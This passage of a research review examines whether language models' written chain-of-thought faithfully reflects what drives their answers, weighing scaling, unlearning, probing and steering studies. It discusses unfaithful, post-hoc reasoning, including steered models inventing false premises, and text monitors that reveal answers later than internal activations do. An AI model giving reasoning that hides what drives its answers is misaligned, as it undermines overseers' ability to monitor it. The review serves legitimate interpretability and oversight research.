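Lanham and colleagues controlled difficulty by having the models add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits. In one problem, the largest model added 95, 86, 98, 42, 16, 63, 58 and 34 in pairs, then added the four results to get 492. The models had to write the total instead of picking an option. The two smallest models did not do this consistently, so the researchers left them out. The match rate rose with model size on every kind of sum, and for each model it was higher on easier sums.

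This supports their explanation well, because difficulty varies while the type of task stays the same. But the test also comes close to measuring plain arithmetic ability. Two wrong totals will seldom match, so the match rate is roughly the share of sums that a model gets right both with and without working. A model that can add four numbers without writing anything will have a high match rate whether or not it uses the working it writes.

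### The replication on open models

Bentham and colleagues repeated the study on three families of open models: Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Google's FLAN-T5 (77 million to 11 billion, plus the related FLAN-UL2 with 20 billion) and Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion).

Larger Llama 2 models also depended less on their reasoning on most tasks. With the options shuffled, the match rate rose between 7 and 70 billion parameters on six of the eight tasks, for example from 76% to 91% on ARC Easy. It fell on AQuA and MMLU, where reasoning helped the largest model most, raising its accuracy by 10 and 12 points. This fits the original explanation, since a model that still needs its reasoning should continue to depend on it.

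The turning point at 13 billion parameters did not replicate. Bentham and colleagues place it below 7 billion for Llama 2 and at 1 billion for Pythia. The Pythia result is weak evidence for any turning point. Pythia's match rate fell from about 99% at 70 million parameters to 31–42% at 1 billion, but at 2.8 billion it was the same or lower on seven of the eight tasks. With the options in their original order, it rose on four tasks. None of these models did much better than guessing, so a growing ability to answer without reasoning can't explain the rises.

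The FLAN-T5 models showed no clear trend, and some of their published figures look like mistakes. On ARC Easy with the answer options in their original order, the models with 77 million, 2.85 billion and 11.3 billion parameters all have the same accuracy and the same match rate to two decimal places.

Bentham and colleagues also report that difficulty had no effect, but they tested whether the model that depends most on its reasoning is larger when the task is harder. For both two-digit and three-digit addition, that model was Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. They acknowledge that three sizes may be too few to show a shift. Their result does not contradict the finding that a given model depends more on its reasoning for harder sums.

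### Letter preferences and the normalised score

Bentham and colleagues' main objection concerns small models, which may pick the same letter every time when they cannot answer a multiple-choice question. In the original version of TruthfulQA, the correct option is always A. The smallest Pythia model scored 100% on it without reasoning, but 26% after the researchers shuffled the options. Such a model's answer doesn't depend on the question, so it stays the same with and without written reasoning, and the model appears not to use that reasoning.

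The original score is the match rate over n questions:

U = (1/n) Σ 1[NoCoT(x) = CoT(x)]

Here, 1[...] equals 1 if the two answers to question x agree and 0 if they do not. To measure letter preference, Bentham and colleagues also shuffled the options, giving a new version x̃ of each question, and counted how often the model picked the same letter without reasoning:

N = (1/n) Σ 1[NoCoT(x) = NoCoT(x̃)]

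They then divided the match rate by this figure:

normalised score = U / N

They call both U and the normalised score "unfaithfulness", so a low score is supposed to be good. The following cases are invented and assume four options.

| Model | U | N | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Guesses at random each time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Answers by content and keeps 90% of its answers after reasoning | 0.90 | 0.25 | 3.6 |

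The model that answers by content has an N of 0.25 because shuffling leaves its chosen option under the same letter a quarter of the time. Its normalised score can therefore be as high as 4.

Without normalisation, the model that always picks B looks less faithful than the one that answers by content. With normalisation, it looks much more faithful, even though its trace has no effect on its answer. For models that cannot do the task, a low normalised score is therefore not evidence that they use their reasoning.

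The paper plots the normalised scores without listing them, but readers can check this example against its tables. In a further test, Bentham and colleagues ordered the options one way for the no-CoT answer and another way for the answer after reasoning. They counted how often the model chose the same option, whatever its letter. The table shows four of their results on ARC Easy.

| Model | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Match rate, same order (%) | Match rate, different orders (%) |
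|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million | 25.6 | 99.4 | 25.0 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 26.4 | 31.4 | 24.2 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 72.4 | 75.5 | 67.3 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 90.9 | 91.1 | 89.2 |

The smallest Pythia model behaves almost exactly like the model that always picks B. Its match rate falls to chance when the order changes, while the largest Llama 2 model's stays almost the same. With different orders, the Llama 2 model's match rate is 3.6 times the Pythia model's, the same ratio as between the normalised scores in the invented example.

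### The link with accuracy

Across all the models and tasks, the match rate had almost no relation to accuracy before normalisation (R² = 0.025, where 1 would mean that the points lie on a straight line). After normalisation, R² was 0.74, and with the options in different orders it was 0.86. Bentham and colleagues argue that the normalised score may therefore simply reflect accuracy, and they warn against using changes of answer to measure faithfulness. They reject the idea that a more accurate model automatically gives less faithful reasoning.

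The formula suggests a further point that Bentham and colleagues do not make, which is that normalisation probably creates part of this link itself. Suppose that a model knows the correct option for a share k of four-option questions and always picks the same letter for the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.25 + 0.75k

N = k/4 + (1 − k) = 1 − 0.75k = 1.25 − accuracy

The normalised score is U divided by (1.25 − accuracy), so it rises with accuracy even if U stays the same. If three such models each had a match rate of 0.8 and had accuracies of 30%, 60% and 90%, their normalised scores would be about 0.8, 1.2 and 2.3. Using different orders has a similar effect, because a model that knows none of the answers can't score much above 25%.

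However, normalisation accounts for only part of the link between match rate and accuracy. In the 24 results in the paper's tables for Llama 2 with the options in the same order, the match rate without normalisation fits accuracy with an R² of about 0.87. The overall fit is poor largely because the smallest Pythia models combine match rates near 100% with accuracy near chance.

Part of the link in Llama 2 is arithmetic. The largest model answered 93% of ARC Easy questions correctly without reasoning and 91% with it, so it must have given the same correct answer both times on at least 84% of them. Reasoning could therefore have changed at most 16% of its answers, however closely the model followed what it had written.

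Bentham and colleagues are therefore right that a high match rate in an accurate model is poor evidence of unfaithfulness. But the match rate's correlation with accuracy does not discredit it as a measure of whether the model needs its trace. If models need written reasoning less on questions they can answer without it, any good measure of that need will correlate with accuracy. Bentham and colleagues also suggest that larger models may store in their weights the knowledge that a trace would spell out, and propose testing this by editing the weights.

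### Harder tasks for the same model

Jia and Mu also compared the effects of the mistakes they inserted across tasks of different difficulty. They used only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so low accuracy on a task could not by itself produce a wrong answer. The table shows each model's accuracy on each set of questions and how often the mistake led to a wrong answer.

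| Model | GSM8K (%), accuracy / mistake carried through | MMLU (%), accuracy / carried through | BIG-Bench Hard (%), accuracy / carried through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5 / 3.9 | 74.8 / 22.3 | 57.9 / 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3 / 12.4 | 40.8 / 62.8 | 40.1 / 65.5 |
| 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 38.5 / 5.1 | 52.4 / 2.7 | 20.2 / 16.8 |

Each model carried more mistakes through on the tasks where it was less accurate. The distilled model fits this pattern because it was more accurate on MMLU than on GSM8K and carried fewer mistakes through on MMLU, although Jia and Mu treat that lower rate as an exception. But overall it carried through far fewer mistakes than its accuracy would suggest, perhaps because reasoning models check their work more.

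GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard differ in more than difficulty, so comparing subjects within MMLU is a better test of its effect. The subjects all use the same four-option format, and Jia and Mu inserted the same kinds of mistake into each. Gemma carried through 7.5% of mistakes in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. Human annotators who checked a random sample from all three sets found smaller differences but the same order, with 0% on GSM8K, 15% on MMLU and 24% on BIG-Bench Hard.

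Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation explained by their statistical model to difficulty and less than 1% to the type of mistake. This split understates how much the type can matter within a task. On multi-step arithmetic problems, Gemma carried through 64.5% of altered numbers but 18.6% of misleading statements.

A model that carries a mistake from its trace into its answer may depend on the trace because it has no other way to reach an answer. On easier questions, it can recalculate or recall what it needs. This supports Lanham and colleagues' explanation without relying on the match rate, but none of these models has more than 9 billion parameters.

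### A task that needs written steps

Large models may depend less on their traces because they don't need them. If so, dependence should not fall with model size on a task that even large models can't do without writing. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested this by having models track four letters in four boxes through 2 to 24 swaps. The models wrote the full arrangement after each swap, so Xin could work out exactly what every step should contain. There are 24 possible arrangements, so a guess is right about 4% of the time. Without written steps, no model did clearly better than this on problems with four or more swaps.

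Xin replaced the arrangement at one step with a different valid one, removed the later steps and let the model continue. A model that follows the altered step applies the remaining swaps to the new arrangement. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3 did this in 16–18% of cases at 0.6 billion parameters and in 97–100% at 14 billion. The rate rose from 27% at 1 billion parameters to 98% at 12 billion for Gemma 3, and from 7% at 1 billion to 73% at 8 billion for Llama 3.

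Across 25 models, the rate correlated at 0.99 with how accurately a model wrote the steps when nobody altered them. On this task, more accurate models therefore depended more on their written steps, whereas in the studies by Lanham and colleagues and Bentham and colleagues they mostly depended on them less.

Larger models follow altered steps more often, probably in large part because they are better at the task. To follow an altered step to the end, a model must also carry out the remaining swaps correctly. Xin tried to account for this by using only problems where the model's own steps were correct up to the change. The smallest Qwen3 models still followed the altered step only 39–44% of the time, and Xin concludes that small models depend less on their steps even when those steps are right. But the models could still have made mistakes in the later swaps.

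A model that ignored the altered step and tracked the boxes some other way would end with the original correct arrangement. The smallest Qwen3 models reached that arrangement in only 3–4% of cases. In 55–77% they produced arrangements that fitted neither the altered step nor the original problem, so they seem to have made mistakes rather than bypassed the trace. The results show that dependence on the trace need not fall as models grow, but they are weaker evidence that it rises.

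Larger models tend to recover better from mistakes inserted into their reasoning on maths problems, which might seem to contradict these results. Xin points out that a wrong number in that reasoning usually conflicts with something in the question, so a capable model can recalculate it. But with the boxes, a model would have to redo every earlier swap without writing it down to recover the true arrangement.

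When a problem had only two swaps, larger models could sometimes solve it without written steps. Accuracy without those steps rose from 9% in the smallest Qwen3 assistant to 58% in the largest. Xin expects that models will eventually depend less on short traces as this ability grows.

### Other measures of size and accuracy

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations while it was still reasoning. It compared DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, with four distilled models of 1.5 to 32 billion. On MMLU questions, the probe predicted the largest model's answer accurately very early in the trace, but it started near chance for the smallest. This supports the idea that larger models need the trace less, although the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results. Training could also explain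 some of the difference between DeepSeek-R1 and the others, because only the four smaller models are distilled.

The effect of deleting a single step varies less regularly with model size. On GSM8K, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* found that a deletion changed the answer 3.6% of the time for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.8% for GPT-5.4. The average for six small models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters was 55%, but the rate was over 90% for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 32 and 70 billion parameters. The small models averaged only 8% when judging whether a text was positive or negative. The paper argues that using reinforcement learning to train models to reason matters most.

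Two problems weaken that argument. Grok-4's developer has not said how its reasoning mode was trained, so the paper infers from the mode's behaviour in the tests that it lacked such training. The same behaviour cannot then be evidence for the effect of training. The figures for OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored highest overall, also look doubtful. When the researchers gave it a single step from a trace judging whether a text was positive or negative, it returned to its original answer only 1.6% of the time, though guessing would have matched that answer about half the time. Many of the answers counted as changed may have been missing or unreadable.

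Zhao and colleagues found that larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, but this finding also concerns single steps rather than whether the model could manage without the whole trace. In separate research on planted hints, *Lie to Me* (2026) tested twelve open reasoning models and found that training method and model family predicted whether a trace mentioned the hint better than parameter count did.

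Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, tested whether models depend on the steps that appear to support their answers. A language model identifies, for each step and for the answer, the smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows. The researchers then compare the tested model's predictions when it has all the earlier steps, only the supporting ones, or none. For the final answer,

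unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

where D₂ is the information that the answer draws from its supporting steps and D₁ is the extra information it draws from other steps. In the television trace, the last sentence alone supports the answer D. If the first sentence also affected the model's choice in some way that the last did not convey, the effect would count towards D₁.

Liu and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on two sets of maths problems and one set of questions that require combining several facts. Unfaithfulness was not consistently linked to whether the answer was correct. For the largest model, wrong answers had slightly lower unfaithfulness scores than right ones on both maths sets, but higher scores on the factual questions. Answers with higher scores were consistently less certain, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.80. Some of this correlation may follow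 from how unfaithfulness is defined, because the other steps can add almost nothing when the supporting steps already make an answer certain.

This does not conflict with the link that Bentham and colleagues found, because Liu and colleagues compare right and wrong answers from the same model, not models of different ability. Their score also does not measure the direct route from question to answer, since the model is given the question in every condition. If a model answered from the question alone, D₁ and D₂ would both be close to zero and their ratio would mean little.

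D₂ alone is closer to what the other studies call dependence. For the largest model, D₂ was higher for wrong answers than for right ones on all three sets of questions, though the difference was weaker in the other models. We would expect this if a model relies more on its reasoning when a question is hard for it.

### Which claim about size holds

The best-supported claim is that, among models able to do a multiple-choice task, the more capable ones more often give the same answer with and without reasoning. This holds on most of the tasks tested, both for the larger models of Lanham and colleagues and for Llama 2. The rise in dependence on reasoning from the smallest models up to 13 billion parameters is much less certain, because a preference for certain answer letters could have produced it. Bentham and colleagues could not check the original models for this preference because those models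 were not public.

These results don't support a general claim that larger models ignore their traces. How well a model can do a particular task without writing is a better guide to its dependence on the trace than its size is, and this ability is growing. Claude Opus 4.5 could already solve many of Greenblatt's competition problems without writing, while Xin tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters. Choosing a smaller model to get more dependence, as Lanham and colleagues suggested, makes sense only for tasks that the larger model can do without a trace. On tasks that neither model can do without one, the smaller model would probably just make more mistakes.

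## Tests that change or read the model's internals

Deleting a fact from a trace does not delete it from the model's weights, the numbers set in training that hold what the model has learned. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues argue in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) that this is a basic flaw in tests that edit the text, because the model may restore the missing fact when it answers.

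Suppose a model has to pick which of four objects conducts electricity. In its trace, it writes that metals conduct electricity and then picks the copper coin. If researchers delete the sentence about metals, the model can still pick the coin because it learned the fact in training. So the fact may have contributed to the original answer even if the answer stays the same without the sentence.

Contextual faithfulness means that the answer depends on the text of the trace. Researchers could test it here by changing the sentence to state that metals block electricity, then checking whether the model still answers "the coin". Parametric faithfulness means that the stated reasoning agrees with the knowledge stored in the model's weights. To test that, researchers would have to remove from the weights the knowledge that metals conduct electricity.

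### Unlearning one step

Tutek and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 230 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. They split each model's written reasoning into sentences, about eight per question.

The researchers then made the model unlearn one sentence, using negative preference optimisation, a training method that makes a chosen text less likely. They trained for five rounds and changed only one weight matrix in each layer, in the part of the network where earlier research suggests models store facts. They targeted only the sentence's nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers, because otherwise the model often lost its ability to write reasoning at all. A penalty kept its predictions for sentences from other traces close to the original model's. They started again from the original model for each new sentence.

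Three checks show whether the unlearning worked. Efficacy is the relative fall in the probability of the unlearned sentence:

E = (p_before − p_after) / p_before

A fall from 0.50 to 0.30 would give an efficacy of 40%. Specificity is the share of 20 other questions from the same set on which the model keeps its answer. The last check is accuracy on MMLU, which should stay the same if the model has kept its general ability. Average efficacy ranged from 19% to 72% across models and question sets, specificity was about 95% or higher, and MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 0.3 points. The researchers did not aim for 100% efficacy, since a model that can no longer produce the sentence would probably be damaged in other ways.

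Finally, the altered model gives a no-CoT answer, which the researchers compare with the original model's. The hard score for a trace is 1 if unlearning any of its sentences changes the answer, and 0 otherwise. The soft score for sentence i is the probability that the original answer loses:

soft score = p(y | original model) − p(y | model without sentence i)

where y is the original answer. If its probability falls from 0.80 to 0.35, the soft score is 0.45.

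### Unlearning compared with adding mistakes

The table shows how often each method changed the answer. The first figure is for unlearning (the hard score averaged over questions) and the second for adding a mistake to the text.

| Model | ARC Challenge (%) | OpenBookQA (%) | Sports plausibility (%) | StrategyQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 39.6 / 16.2 | 44.3 / 18.0 | 29.3 / 29.9 | 30.7 / 32.3 |
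| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.4 / 31.1 | 68.6 / 45.9 | 64.9 / 65.5 | 71.0 / 48.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.0 / 31.6 | 60.0 / 35.7 | 45.3 / 36.8 | 48.2 / 30.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 39.1 / 27.6 | 46.2 / 38.5 | 54.0 / 52.2 | 22.2 / 49.7 |

Unlearning changed more answers in 12 of the 16 cases, and Tutek and colleagues conclude that tests on the text may underestimate faithfulness. The clearest exception was Phi-3-mini on StrategyQA, where unlearning also had its lowest efficacy, 19%.

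The design of the comparison favours unlearning, however. Lanham and colleagues deleted everything after the mistake and let the model continue, whereas Tutek and colleagues put the mistake into the finished trace and left the other sentences in place. One question asks whether Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The altered first sentence calls him a talented mathematician, but the rest of the trace still says that his lyrics are about storytelling and wordplay rather than mathematics. A model could read the whole trace and still answer no. Tutek and colleagues also used only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, where we would expect the text to matter least.

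The hard score can also exaggerate the effect, because it gives each question about eight chances to change. The rates for single sentences are more informative. Unlearning one sentence changed Llama-3-8B's answer to the same question 20% of the time on ARC Challenge and 14% on StrategyQA, but changed its answers to other questions only about 2% and 4% of the time. The lower figures are averages over all five rounds, so the damage after the last round was probably somewhat greater. Even so, unlearning a sentence affected its own question far more than others, which is good evidence that the unlearning removed something relevant. A different sentence on the same topic may have worked as well, though. Unlearning one that the model never wrote would show how much the wording of the trace matters.

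Across models, question sets and training strengths, efficacy and the hard score had a correlation of about 0.93. Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that the traces are generally faithful. But stronger unlearning also does more general damage. At the highest strength they tried with Llama-3.2-3B on ARC Challenge, unlearning changed the answer on 97% of questions, but it also changed 19% of answers to other questions. The correlation would look much the same if that damage caused some of the answer changes.

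Fifteen volunteers rated how well 100 sentences supported the model's answer, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the soft scores (0.15). The correlation rose to 0.27 when sentences whose removal made the original answer more likely were left out. Each sentence had only one rating, so some of the disagreement may be noise, but reading a trace seems to be a poor way to find the knowledge the answer depends on.

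### What unlearning can establish

This test shows that knowledge stated in the trace also affects the answer when the model writes nothing. It cannot show that the model reads what it writes, because the altered model answers without a trace. Unlearning is useful when a model chooses the coin immediately, because it knows that metals conduct electricity, and then explains this correctly. Such a model would do well on the test, although cutting its trace short would not change its answer.

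This test cannot be used where the trace changed the answer, because the no-CoT answer would then come from a different process. It also works badly for mathematics and code. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* that numbers and operators appear in many unrelated problems, so making them less likely does not erase one particular step. The test also covers only what the trace states, so it would miss an influence that the model never mentions.

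If the answer doesn't change, the unlearning may have failed, the model may have had another way to reach the answer, or the trace may be unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their score as a lower bound on faithfulness. The score is a lower bound only if general damage to the model caused none of the changes in its answers.

### Whether the two kinds of faithfulness go together

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, applied both kinds of test to traces in which a model had followed a planted hint without mentioning it. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test by unlearning passed, for every task and type of hint. Replacing the trace with an ellipsis changed fewer answers, 60% at most. For Gemma-3-4B, more traces passed the ellipsis test than the unlearning test. They conclude that no single measure fully captures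 faithfulness.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the two tests mostly cover different traces. The unlearning test only uses traces where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. A trace passes the ellipsis test when removing the reasoning changes the answer, so most traces that pass it are not eligible for unlearning. The different results for Gemma and Llama therefore don't come from running both tests on the same set of traces.

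Sun and colleagues trained models to score higher on one measure and checked whether they also improved on others. They sampled several traces for each question, scored them, and trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring trace or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two question sets, OpenBookQA and LogiQA. They measured parametric faithfulness as the share of steps for which unlearning the step changed the model's answer.

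Training on a contextual measure raised parametric faithfulness in 40 of 48 cases. Training on parametric faithfulness raised contextual measures in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. The gains were small. On OpenBookQA, training on the filler-token test raised parametric faithfulness the most, increasing the share of influential steps by about 4 percentage points, while training on the adding-mistakes test increased it by 1 point.

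The paper recommends parametric faithfulness as the more reliable training target because its gains carry over more consistently. The counts hardly support this, since 47 of 55 is 85% and 40 of 48 is 83%. The 55 cases also leave out one poorly performing pairing of model and training method on LogiQA, which the 48 include. The evidence better supports the paper's other claim, that the two kinds of faithfulness tend to rise together, although some of the shared gain may be a general effect of fine-tuning, since accuracy on OpenBookQA also rose.

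The contextual measures did not always improve together. Training on one of the four tests that alter the trace raised the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. Training on adding mistakes lowered the rewording score in 8 of 12 cases. This makes sense because a model does well on the adding-mistakes test by changing its answer when the text changes, and on the rewording test by keeping it. A model that becomes more sensitive to every change in its trace would improve on adding mistakes and get worse on rewording.

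### Reading the answer from the activations

Unlearning changes what a model knows before it answers, but researchers can also read an unchanged model's activations while it writes. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues used probes, forced answers and a monitor to predict the final answer from unfinished traces by DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and either predicted the model's final answer or gave none. The questions came from a corrected version of MMLU and from GPQA-Diamond, which is harder.

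A probe that read one token at a time predicted DeepSeek-R1's MMLU answers with 32% accuracy, barely above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. The researchers therefore used a probe that takes a weighted average over all the tokens so far and learns which ones to weight most. Its accuracy was 88%, averaged over all points in the trace. Information about the answer is apparently concentrated at certain tokens.

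On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident in the final answer before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods were less accurate at the start and improved at more similar rates.

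Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model continues to deliberate in writing although its answer is already clear from its activations. They do not mean that the model is deceiving anyone. Their measure of performative reasoning compares how quickly the monitor's accuracy rose during the trace with how quickly the accuracy of the other two methods rose. A value near zero means that the rates were about the same.

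| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very large for DeepSeek-R1 and smaller for gpt-oss-120b. The researchers trained the probes only on MMLU, which could make GPQA-Diamond answers look harder to read early on. But forced answers need no training and show the same contrast, so the probes' training can't fully explain it.

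The measure compares how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise, so it misses a constant gap between them. If the probe stayed at 90% accuracy and the monitor at 40%, the value would be zero even though the text concealed the answer throughout. The near-zero figures for DeepSeek-R1 therefore show that the text and the activations became informative at the same pace, but they don't show that the text revealed everything.

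The monitor's instructions also widened the gap, because they told it not to solve the question itself and to give no answer if the text showed no clear preference. A monitor that was free to guess could probably have predicted many of the MMLU answers by working out the correct ones. The gap is a fair measure of how late the text reveals the answer, but an overseer might still have been able to know the answer sooner.

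### Signs of doubt

The same probes can test whether a model is really uncertain when it writes "wait" or changes course. Boppana and colleagues picked out the DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU in which the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90%. The model changed course in 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% of the steps in the others. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

The paper's abstract overstates the pattern when it says that such moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe's confidence shifts a lot, since they were still about half as common in the confident traces. The figures suggest, however, that expressions of doubt often accompany real uncertainty. In one trace about Python, DeepSeek-R1 first favoured the answer that was correct for Python 2. At step 38 it wrote that Python 3 works differently, and the probe switched to the new answer at about the same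 time. Overall, though, changes of course did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence, and the results depended on how many steps apart the two could be and still count as coinciding.

### Information that is present but not used

A probe's success shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but the model may not be using that information. Belinkov (2021) describes this in *Probing Classifiers* as a main limitation of the method, because the probe is trained separately from the model. A probe trained on thousands of examples may learn to detect a pattern that has little effect on what the model writes.

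*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it. In one case, the researchers erased the part-of-speech information from a model's internal representation of the word "ran" and checked whether the model's predictions changed. They found that the model did not necessarily rely on information that a probe could read easily.

A further problem with reasoning traces is that the answer a model favours can change along the way. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studied calculations that involve carrying digits. Probes could read information about the carries inside the trace, though less accurately than at the prompt or the answer. But the model's favoured answer kept changing, and usually became reliably correct only near the end. The paper therefore warns against treating early probe confidence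 as a commitment. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates two signals that a probe might confuse, one for the final answer and one for whatever the model is about to write next.

Boppana and colleagues trained another probe on random labels to rule out the possibility that their original probe was computing the answers by itself. The new probe did no better than chance. This is a weak control, because random labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new questions, so the new probe would have failed even if it could compute answers by itself. The control therefore doesn't show that the original probe was unable to solve MMLU questions by itself, though a weighted average is probably too simple to do so.

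The forced answers are better evidence because the model produces them itself. On MMLU they were accurate from the start, so DeepSeek-R1 could evidently use the early information when it had to answer. It is still unclear whether the model used that information when it was free to continue. The boundary probes of Scalena and colleagues don't resolve this either, because the probes were trained on forced answers.

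### Steering the answer

Researchers have to change a signal to show that it can affect the answer. Brauer and colleagues did this by transplanting internal states between problems at the filler tokens. A more common method is steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model writes.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tested five instruction-tuned models on four sets of yes-or-no questions. The researchers took the activations at the last token before the written reasoning, averaged them separately for questions the model later answered yes and no, and subtracted one average from the other. The resulting direction predicted the final answer almost perfectly on questions about anachronisms and social behaviour. It was least accurate on logical deduction, where reasoning raised the models' accuracy by about 10 points on average, slightly more than on any other task.

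They then added multiples of this direction at every token the model wrote. For every model and task, this flipped answers more often than adding a random direction of the same length. The models' reasoning changed in two main ways. In one, the model invented a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and reasoned from it to the new answer. In the other, the premises stayed true but the conclusion did not follow from them.

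In the second pattern, the steering evidently changed the answer without going through the stated reasoning. The first pattern is harder to interpret, because the model may have chosen the answer and invented a reason for it, or the steering may have produced the false premise, which then led to the answer. The researchers also kept steering while the model wrote its answer, which they acknowledge may have influenced the choice directly. The experiment shows that a direction present before the trace can affect the answer, but not that it normally determines the answer. In the one reasoning model they tested, they could predict the answer with some success but could rarely change it.

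Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with reasoning models. They studied the decision whether to call a software tool. A probe could predict this decision with high confidence, sometimes before the model had written any reasoning. Steering changed the model's behaviour in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. When it did, the model often justified the new decision in its trace instead of resisting it, with no sign that something else had changed the decision.

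### Steering a model towards or away from a step

Zhao and colleagues steered whether a model uses a particular reasoning step. They averaged the activations at the ends of steps with high True-Thinking Scores, then subtracted the average for low-scoring steps to get a direction. Adding this direction to a step's tokens in a single layer should make the model use the step more, while subtracting it should make the model disregard the step.

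They tested both engagement and disengagement on reasoning steps whose numbers they had altered. In the engagement test, the model had ignored the altered step and answered correctly, so steering it to use the step should make its answer wrong. In the disengagement test, the altered step had led the model to a wrong answer, so steering it away from the step should restore the correct one. The table shows how often the answer flipped on MATH at the most effective layer, first with a random vector and then with the steering direction, which came from a different set of competition problems.

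| Model | Made to use the step (%), random / direction | Made to disregard it (%), random / direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 / 49.8 | 30.2 / 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1 | 5.0 / 14.0 | 47.9 / 54.2 |
| Nemotron | 21.5 / 59.5 | 44.6 / 56.3 |

The engagement results are impressive for two of the three models. Random vectors of the same length caused far fewer errors, which suggests that steering didn't just damage the model's reasoning. But the test counts any wrong answer as a success, and it would be more convincing if it checked whether the new answer was the one the altered number implied.

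The disengagement results are weaker. Random vectors restored the correct answer in 30–48% of cases on MATH. For Nemotron on AIME problems, they did so in 77% of cases, compared with 91% for the direction itself. Disturbing a misleading step in almost any way seems to help the model ignore it, so only the difference between the direction and a random vector is evidence for a specific signal. For Llama-3.1 on MATH, that difference was about six percentage points.

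Steering also changed the model's attention to the step, which rose by an average of 193% when the researchers added the direction and fell by 32% when they subtracted it. But directly scaling up the attention to a step in one layer made the distilled model use it in only 10% of the MATH cases, so attention does not seem to be the whole mechanism.

In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues corrupted the early steps of a trace but left a later, correct check intact. They selected cases in which the model ignored the check and answered wrongly. Steering the model towards the check corrected up to about 51% of these answers. Steering that only damaged the model in a general way would be unlikely to produce correct answers this often, though random vectors did restore many in the disengagement test. The result suggests that a model can fail to use a correct check in the text even when it is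 able to use it.

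## What can distort the results

Many traces end by stating their answer. If researchers corrupt the end of such a trace, they change the stated answer along with the reasoning before it. A fall in accuracy may then mean only that the model copies its answer from the last line.

### Stated answers

Garcia measured this effect in *The Last Word Often Wins* using GSM8K's worked solutions, which usually end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24". Garcia divided each solution into thirds and corrupted one third at a time, adding 1 to its numbers and swapping words such as "plus" and "minus". Qwen2.5-3B then answered from the altered solution. In another version, Garcia removed the answer sentence but kept the reasoning.

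| Part corrupted | Accuracy with the answer line (%) | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 96 |
| First third | 98 | 94 |
| Middle third | 97 | 90 |
| Last third | 21 | 92 |

When the original format's answer line was included, corrupting the last third of the reasoning lowered accuracy by 76 points, while corrupting the other parts did not lower it. Without the line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points, slightly less than corrupting the middle third did. Researchers who tested only the original format would have concluded that the final steps matter most. The paper describes the comparison as matched on 300 problems, although the accuracies it gives for the original format come from 100. The difference between 76 and 4 points is too large for this discrepancy to matter much.

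The pattern reversed on 60 made-up problems whose last steps do not state the answer. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored 80% with intact solutions, 70% when Garcia corrupted the last third, and 3% when Garcia corrupted the first third, which defined the quantities in the problem.

Garcia also combined correct and corrupted reasoning with correct and wrong answer lines.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen2.5-3B accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B accuracy (%) |
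|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95 | 99 |
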